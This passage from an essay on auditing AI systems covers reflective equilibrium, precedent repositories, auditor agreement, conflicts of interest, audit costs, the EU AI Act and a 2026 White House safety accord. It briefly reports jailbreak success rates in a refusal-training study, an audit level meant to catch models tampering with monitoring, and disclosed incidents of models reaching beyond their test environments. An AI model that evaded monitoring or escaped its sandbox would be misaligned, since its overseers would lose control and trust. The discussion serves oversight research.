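Under the revised principle, the score in the example seems unsuitable for choosing whom to investigate for fraud. Frequent changes of income give people more chances to make a mistake, but they aren't evidence of dishonesty. Such changes might justify a letter asking someone to confirm their income.

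The audit question also changes from "Has the agency tested the score for bias?" to "How often did the agency check honest people in each group over the past three years, and how much money did they lose or have to wait for?" An agency with complete paperwork could still fail because of its answer. To answer, the agency would also have to check some recipients at random, because otherwise it would know nothing about people with low scores. The principle still doesn't specify how many more letters single parents may get than everyone else.

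### Prejudice and disagreement

One objection is that the method might only make prejudices consistent. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that strong belief in a judgement is no reason to think it credible. Officials convinced that foreigners cheat could adjust their principles to fit that conviction and end up with a consistent defence of the Dutch score.

Defenders reply that this describes a narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, the officials would have to consider the evidence, including that investigators find more fraud wherever they look harder. That reply works if someone brings up the evidence and the officials are willing to listen. But Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the relevant principles and arguments, and an assessment team with a deadline will consider far fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites an experiment in which the order and wording of examples influenced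 professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Assessors can at least show the same examples to different people in different orders.

People may also reach different conclusions. One team might accept the score because stolen benefits hurt honest recipients, while another rejects it because of the burden on single parents. T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, recommends going back to find where two people diverged and asking whether either would now decide differently. If neither would, both positions may be justified. A philosopher can accept that result, but the agency has to either use the score or not. Managers can use the method to see what they are choosing between, but someone with the authority to decide still has to choose.

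Peter Singer has called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", because its defenders respond to every criticism by adding it to the list of things to consider. Scanlon admits that the charge is largely correct but points out that the method does rule out treating any class of judgements as beyond question from the start. The more practical worry for an audit is that any team can claim to have reached reflective equilibrium. A reader can check this only if the team recorded which principles and judgements it changed, and why.

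### An ethical assurance argument

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) make the method part of a larger template for arguing that it is ethically acceptable to use a particular system in a particular setting. The template is written in the notation that engineers use for safety cases. Using a system is ethically acceptable, in their sense, when nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it.

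The top claim depends on a justice argument, which is that the system distributes benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy fairly. This argument builds on three others, which address whether the system brings real benefits, whether its developers and operators have managed the risks, and whether it unduly restricts people's control over their lives. Each of the three produces a table, which the paper calls a matrix, showing who receives the benefits, bears the risks or faces the restrictions. A fifth argument, on transparency, supports the other four by requiring that people can get truthful and relevant information about the system and the decisions behind it.

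The paper's example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. Put together, parts of its tables might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | A lone passenger at night can't stop the taxi from picking up a drunken stag party |
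| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Collisions, cameras that film them | They may be unable to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions |
| Human taxi drivers | None obvious | Loss of work | The same as for pedestrians |
| Developer and operator | Revenue | Legal, financial and reputational trouble | The paper doesn't consider any |

The team then checks the distribution, first for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risks and gets nothing in return. The taxi drivers are in this position, so the city would have to compensate them or call off the service. Next, the team asks whether the service would entrench inequalities, for instance if disabled people couldn't use it or poorer residents had to go further to find affordable transport.

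The last step is reflective equilibrium. Specialists from several fields meet the affected groups, or representatives those groups trust. Together they work back and forth between ethical principles, technical, legal and financial facts, and their own intuitions about the tables. They propose changes until everyone can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise. In the example, the council might agree to publish air-quality data and to reconsider the service if the air got worse, and the taxi drivers might get retraining. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, present so that the richest participants don't dominate.

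The welfare example shows that this template also needs testing against concrete cases. A random check burdens honest recipients and gives them nothing obvious in return, so a strict reading of the first step would forbid even random checks. The assessor could count a well-run benefits system as a benefit to these recipients, or could relax the rule for very small burdens, but the template doesn't determine which is better.

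Porter and colleagues discuss the casuist's objection that hard cases are unique and that relying on four principles can prevent a proper appreciation of them. They answer that reasoning from cases can complement principles, and that their template is a starting point for judgement, not a checklist. They acknowledge that, as of 2022, they had not applied the template to a real system and had no agreed way to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or limits on autonomy. They also left open when a limit on autonomy is "undue" and whom the argument should cover, for example whether it should include the people who mine the minerals for the taxi's electronics, or future generations.

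The procedure also does not fully match the definition. Under the definition, a system is acceptable if nobody could *reasonably* reject it, but the meeting ends when nobody present rejects it. An unreasonable participant could block a fair service, and a timid or badly informed group could accept an unfair one.

Later work includes *Fair by design* (2024), which presents an open-source tool for building ethical assurance cases and uses it to argue that a clinical decision-support system is fair. This is a narrower claim than that the system is acceptable overall. The BIG argument for AI safety cases also includes an ethical part.

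In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) start from what users want to know about a system's ethics. They borrow a technique from safety engineering in which the team lists unacceptable losses, including loss of fairness, and traces which actions could lead to them. Ethics experts or regulators then check the evidence. Their example is software that shortlists job applicants. It matters whose requirements the team collects, because the users of such software are mostly recruiters, while rejected applicants are harmed most by its mistakes.

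In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues try to reduce the role of judgement. They represent the seven European requirements and their components as a network, and calculate trustworthiness with algorithms designed to rank web pages by their links. The calculation is repeatable, but people still have to decide what goes into the network and how its parts connect.

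### Repositories of decided cases

The welfare assessor had only two clear cases, but a case repository would supply hundreds. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed one to guide chatbot behaviour and tried out parts of the process on legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 "seed" questions, many of them from an online forum where people ask for legal help. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells the data of its millions of users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. They then held six workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five kinds of answer a chatbot might give, from a refusal to specific advice with facts, and discussed what would make each appropriate. For the game company, it mattered whether any users were children, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data.

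Next, a language model rewrote the seed questions by changing one of these details. It produced three versions of the game company's question, in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it separately, or shared it with the company. The welfare assessor did the same by hand with the Dutch scandal. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer is, and correct any versions that make no sense. Feng and colleagues warn that a question on which people have no firm opinion makes a poor precedent. They hope such a collection will keep general principles and particular judgements in reflective equilibrium.

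The collection has seen little use, though related experiments have gone further. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), nobody had yet used the collection to train a model, but Caputo has joined the team and the work continues.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions guide people better than written rules. They recruited 95 people to decide whether three online communities would remove comments, or how toxic certain groups of people would find a post. Some worked from the written guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past decisions and marked which ones applied, and the researchers derived the verdict from the marked decisions. Using past decisions raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups, and language models that followed the same procedure improved by 21 to 33 points in the same four.

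In those four groups, precedents improved accuracy only when they were binding. Participants who read the past decisions but could then decide freely did no better than people with rules. In the fifth group, a forum where users judge each other's behaviour, only the participants who could decide freely after reading the precedents clearly did better than those with rules. "Accuracy" here means agreement with what the community had decided, so verdicts that followed a prejudiced community's precedents would repeat its prejudice and still count as accurate.

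*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training small language models to refuse harmful requests using detailed safety rules with training them using a few simple rules and example cases. The models trained with cases resisted attempts to trick them somewhat better. On one model, a common attack succeeded 30% of the time after training with cases and 38% after training on the detailed rules. The models trained with cases also refused fewer harmless requests. Detailed rules seemed to make models react to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

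Precedents can also mislead a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (November 2026), Yao, Chen and colleagues gave language models a written policy and 65 borderline requests, such as a refund claim because a holiday flat's hot water ran out after ten minutes. Each request came with three very similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39 percentage points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. The largest Claude and GPT models didn't follow the recorded decisions in this way.

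All six Claude and GPT models had a different problem. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, the models approved requests at a rate 13 to 41 points lower after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water. The effects would probably be smaller for clear-cut requests, but anyone who uses a language model to apply a repository should test how the choice of examples changes its verdicts.

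### What makes a precedent binding

These repositories lack the binding authority that precedent has in common law, the system of judge-made law in England and the United States. A precedent binds because of who decided it. Lord Burrows (2024), a judge on the UK Supreme Court, explains that English courts must follow the decisions of higher courts, and that appeal courts must almost always follow their own. The Supreme Court normally follows its earlier decisions but can depart from them "when it appears right to do so" (UKSC Blog, *New judgment*, 2016). Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw the core of such a system as the requirement that judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with.

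On the usual view, the binding part of a decision is the rule the court relied on to reach it. A later court can "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts that makes the rule inapplicable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* adds that the court may not narrow the rule in a way that implies the earlier case was wrongly decided. If two cases are only similar, the earlier one can still support an argument by analogy, which is weaker.

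Suppose the Dutch scandal counted as a binding precedent against scores that penalise foreigners. An agency whose software penalises people for speaking another language at home might argue that its system is different because it doesn't use nationality. An assessor should reject this argument, since the reason for condemning the Dutch score applies equally to the new one. The agency that compares declared wages with employers' records could rightly argue that the precedent doesn't cover its system, because it responds to something in a person's own claim.

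To make these decisions, the assessor would have to know why the Dutch score was wrong. Feng and colleagues record what their experts considered important, but the public's ratings come without reasons. To save effort, Chen and Zhang asked people only whether a past decision applied, not why. A repository for audits would need a written reason for each verdict, and someone with the authority to make assessors follow a verdict and to overrule it if it proved wrong. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a similar body of precedents for interpreting an AI system's written principles, and raises the question of who should develop it. A company that wrote its own precedents could choose them to suit its products.

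### How precedents become a checklist

Even with a good repository and a well-designed argument, people have to decide which cases to include, which features matter, who speaks for those affected and when to end the discussion. They also have to notice when a new system is unlike anything in the repository. Z-Inspection, which builds its assessments on scenarios, leaves similar decisions to its teams.

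This freedom tends to shrink as decisions accumulate, because busy assessors find it quicker to summarise 50 similar verdicts than to reread them. The summary for fraud scores might read "no use of nationality; payments continue during checks; letter explains the reason". A new assessor would learn a lot from this summary, but a supplier can design a score that satisfies all three items and still sends investigators to the same neighbourhoods every year. An assessor who only compares the system with the summary is doing a checklist assessment, even though every item came from a carefully decided case.

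Some verdicts should become fixed rules. Nobody needs to debate again whether a benefits agency may penalise foreigners, and a rule against it protects people better than a discussion would. The danger is that assessors will apply the summary to systems nobody considered when writing it. An institution could reduce this danger by recording the reasons for each verdict and requiring assessors to name the closest case that went the other way and explain why it doesn't apply. Companies will soon learn to write that explanation too, so someone has to read it and be willing to reject it.

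## Can audits that rely on judgement be consistent, independent and affordable?

An assessor with the authority to reject a company's explanation can be wrong, beholden to the company or too expensive to hire. Critics of substantive assessment raise all three problems, and much of the appeal of checklists is that they seem to avoid them.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they regulate driving. They can ban driving faster than 55 miles an hour, which lawyers call a rule, or ban driving at an excessive speed, which lawyers call a standard. (A technical standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is a published document that may contain both rules and standards in this legal sense.) In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, but for a standard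 they leave much of it to a judge, who decides after people have acted.

Detailed rules cost more to write than general standards but less to apply. Suppose a regulator could spend $2 million on detailed rules for auditing hiring software, which an auditor could apply to each product for $5,000. A general standard, such as a duty of fairness, might cost only $100,000 to write but $100,000 per product to apply. After 20 products, both approaches would have cost $2.1 million, and the rules would be cheaper from then on. The general standard would be much cheaper for a new kind of system that assessors will see only five or six times before the technology changes.

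Kaplow points out that rules can be detailed. A speed limit, for example, could vary with rain, darkness and traffic. But even a detailed rule covers only the situations its drafters foresaw. A standard lets an assessor respond to unforeseen ones, though this makes the verdict harder to predict.

### Would two auditors agree?

Suppose two auditors separately assess the same 100 AI systems, with these results:

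| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Auditor A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 systems, which sounds good. But if each had passed 80% of the systems at random, both would have passed about 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have failed about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68 by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

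kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the table, auditor B passes half of the systems that auditor A fails, so a developer who fails with one auditor has a good reason to try the other.

Kappa also needs careful interpretation. If two auditors assessed the same 100 systems, each passed 50 and they agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. If each passed 95 and they agreed on 90, kappa would be slightly below zero, because they would never fail the same system. A high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since two auditors who use the same poor template may agree almost perfectly.

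Expert judgement can be very inconsistent. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel's 2010 review of 48 studies of journal referees found that agreement between referees had an average kappa of 0.17. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* found no consensus on how to perform an AI audit, which leaves auditors to devise their own procedures. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors of the most capable models use different threat models and scoring schemes, and often don't spell out what counts as a pass, so comparing their results can be meaningless. This evidence on AI audits is indirect, because neither work measured how often two teams reach the same verdict on the same system.

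Fixed rules reduce disagreement between auditors but don't remove it. New York's auditors calculated even a one-line ratio in different ways. Auditors could become more consistent by practising on the same files and comparing their reasons. An oversight body could also send some systems to two firms each year and publish the kappa, a measure of how far the firms agreed, along with the pass rates. Not every disagreement would be a fault, since one team may have noticed something the other missed. Rewarding auditors just for agreeing would be a mistake, because the easiest way to agree is to check only what everyone else checks.

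### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for failing clients may lose business. AI developers also control access to their systems, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill to get it. NTIA, an American government agency, adds in *ecosystem requirements* that nondisclosure agreements can limit what outside testers tell the public. It also cites one large AI company's observation that talent is concentrated inside private laboratories.

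Financial auditors have faced this conflict of interest for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required a board committee independent of management to choose the auditor. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Europe tightened its rules as well, but the German payments company Wirecard still collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing from accounts that its auditor had approved for years.

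Brundage and colleagues conclude that conflicts of interest persist despite the reforms, and that financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud. The public also expects more from an audit than auditors promise. However, accountants routinely examine extremely sensitive information, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep auditors out of AI companies.

One remedy is accreditation, in which a recognised body checks that auditors are competent and impartial. In A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), participants at workshops in Spain called for a recognised profession. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and specialities. Accreditation could keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but competent auditors would still have an incentive to please the clients who pay them.

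Accreditation works better if it can be revoked. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards. It would have to repeat some of the auditors' work, because checking only that their files were complete would be a checklist assessment of substantive audits.

Rotating auditors limits how comfortable they can become with a client. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years, though the company can keep the same firm. Changing firms would separate auditor and client more completely, but the new firm would need time to learn how a complicated company works, and the company needs enough firms to choose from. According to the PCAOB's *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, the four largest accounting firms audit about 80% of the market value of companies listed in the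 United States. The market for testing the most capable AI models is smaller still, with only a few specialised private evaluators.

Under pooled funding, auditors are paid from a common fund rather than directly by the firms they audit. The best evidence for it is probably an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there hired their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the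 other plants to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund alone achieved. The audits were also easier to check than AI audits would be, because an inspector can measure a chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a hiring program is fair. Someone overseeing AI audits could still repeat an auditor's tests and interview the same staff.

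None of this helps an auditor who can't see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, much as financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. That would discourage secrecy, and auditors would not have to choose between a favourable report and no report.

### How much does a careful assessment cost?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which specify how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

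| Level | Time | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's word | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access, staff interviews and repeats of some internal tests | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
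| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware, secure logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 proposal considered only the first level achievable straight away, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples of that level. It recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Labelling audits by level should prevent readers from treating a three-week examination as proof that a company isn't hiding anything.

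For a large developer, these sums are small. A $1 million audit of a model with 100 million users costs a cent per user. It would also be worth the money if it lowered the probability of a $1 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. But much of that loss might fall on other people, so the company has less reason to pay than society has. For a start-up with five employees, even $300,000 could be out of reach. Brundage and colleagues hope that many businesses can rely on one audit of the underlying model, though each would still need to assess how it uses the model.

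#### A trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tried a cheaper method on ordinary systems. The paper sets five requirements for the method: it should examine both how a system is built and what it does, cover every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and come with evidence that it is usable and effective. The paper cites research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence of this last kind.

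In their prototype, the assessor identifies who is responsible for each stage, interviews them and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a "maturity matrix" to rate the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. These ratings determine which of four overall grades the assessor gives, the first of which means that the assessor had inadequate access.

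Kim and colleagues tested the prototype on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. Even these few interviews revealed serious problems. A leader of the document project described pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. One person using the housing tool had wanted information on its effects but had no way to get it.

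The interviews can't show whether the whole method works. Half of the method concerns outcomes, and Kim and colleagues tested little of that half because they didn't collect the tools' data, performance records or documentation. The company had already stopped using the document tool, and nobody who needed housing took part. The research also received funding from PwC, an accounting firm that could benefit from a market for AI assurance.

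Six experts in auditing or governance found the framework fairly comprehensive and easy to learn, but three of them warned of errors, including inconsistent judgements by different assessors. On one of the matrix's scales, for example, a system is "basic" if it "somewhat fits" the business model and "intermediate" if it "mostly fits". Two sensible people could easily disagree about which rating applies, and the study didn't measure how often they would.

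One expert couldn't "fathom" any of their former employers submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues suggest saving money by starting the assessment early, when a team can still abandon a bad idea cheaply. If an outsider had asked one tool's intended users what they needed, that might have saved the cost of building it. But an early assessment can't replace a later one, because nobody knows yet how the finished system will behave.

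#### Certification and automation

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies would pay for assessment if buyers rewarded it. At present, a careful developer and a careless one can make the same promises, and buyers who can't tell them apart won't pay more for either. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

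The proposed remedy is an independent certificate based on what happens to people when an organisation uses the system. A company would need evidence of benefit as well as of limited harm. This is more demanding than a certificate for good procedures, and it would rightly have required evidence that the emergency-call software in Copenhagen helped people. But researchers needed a randomised trial to find out that the alerts there didn't significantly help dispatchers. Only large companies could afford a certificate if every one required such a trial, but a certificate based on a few satisfied customers would mean little.

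*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes cutting costs by automating the checks. It argues that there are too few auditors to review AI agents one at a time, especially agents that exist only briefly and can start copies of themselves. In its framework, a policy specifies what to check, and separate, reusable software gathers the evidence and marks each check as a success or a failure. The software then combines these results into a verdict on each claim, system and organisation, which it keeps up to date. The paper illustrates the framework by applying the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work.

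Automation is well suited to questions with a definite answer that may change overnight, such as whether a system still keeps logs or whether anyone has switched off a filter. An annual audit could miss either change for months. But automation that reduces the evidence to success or failure is a very fast checklist. Software can check every hour that a human reviewer approved each decision, but not whether the reviewer had time to think. Lupo and colleagues gave their framework the top rating for readiness on a benchmark they had designed, which is weak evidence that the framework finds untrustworthy systems.

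### How the EU AI Act combines the two approaches

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are standards in Kaplow's sense. For example, a system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The type of system determines who carries out the conformity assessment:

| System | Assessor |
| --- | --- |
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list | The developer |
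| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws specify, often a notified body |

The developer of a hiring program checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to approve the program before it goes on sale, although authorities can investigate later.

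Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what counts as "effective" oversight. Self-assessment could be substantive if they ask for tests of overseers, or a checklist if they ask only for training records.

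Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the harmonised standards were late. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The delay gives companies more time to learn what the rules require, but job applicants will have to wait longer for any protection.

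### Auditors before standards in the White House Accord

The United States has proceeded in the opposite order. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for controls on the companies' most advanced models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

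In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

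The Accord sets no date by which auditors must finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline with a signed contract, so this part of the Accord works as a checklist.

An auditor who starts work on 1 January can't check compliance with minimum standards that may not exist until the end of the month, but could still test the models, compare the company's conduct with its published safety policies, and verify its public statements. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor could establish which safeguard failed in each incident and whether the company has fixed it. The findings from this substantive work could improve the standards.

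The order of the deadlines may well also lead a company to ask its newly hired expert auditor for help writing its standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own advice. Companies also set their own standards, so one with easy standards could get a cleaner report than a stricter competitor.

Some of the most pointed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai, who runs the AI assurance provider Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit company, also calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

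Rules about qualifications would benefit established firms by keeping out cheaper rivals. The criticism is still sound, since the allegations against Delve describe how bad audits could get when buyers don't check their quality. Desai also accepts that experience in assurance doesn't qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system, and wants the process to stay affordable for smaller developers. The shortage of qualified people extends beyond the Accord. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois law on AI safety requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist.

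### Which parts need judgement?

Like the record of aircraft software, Kaplow's reasoning favours fixed rules for recurring work and judgement for whatever is new. Rules also suit anything that a company would otherwise bargain over with its auditor. Most parts of an assessment contain some of each:

| Part of the assessment | Fixed rule | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the auditor | No financial stake in the result; a waiting period before working for the client | Does this team understand this kind of system? |
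| Access | A minimum set of records and model versions; the report must mention any refusal | What else does the team need to see? |
| Tests | Report every test, including failures, with sample sizes and margins of error | Do the tests resemble real use? |
| Hazards | Check the harms that similar systems have already caused | What could go wrong here that nobody has seen before? |
| Verdict | Give written reasons and an expiry date | Is the remaining risk acceptable, and for whom? |
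| Publication | Register every audit, whatever the result | Which details would help an attacker? |

The boundary between checklists and judgement should move as auditors gain experience. If two audit firms keep disagreeing about a narrow question, such as how many planted errors an overseer must catch, a regulator can study it once and set a number. If companies then learn to plant only obvious errors, auditors will have to choose the errors themselves.
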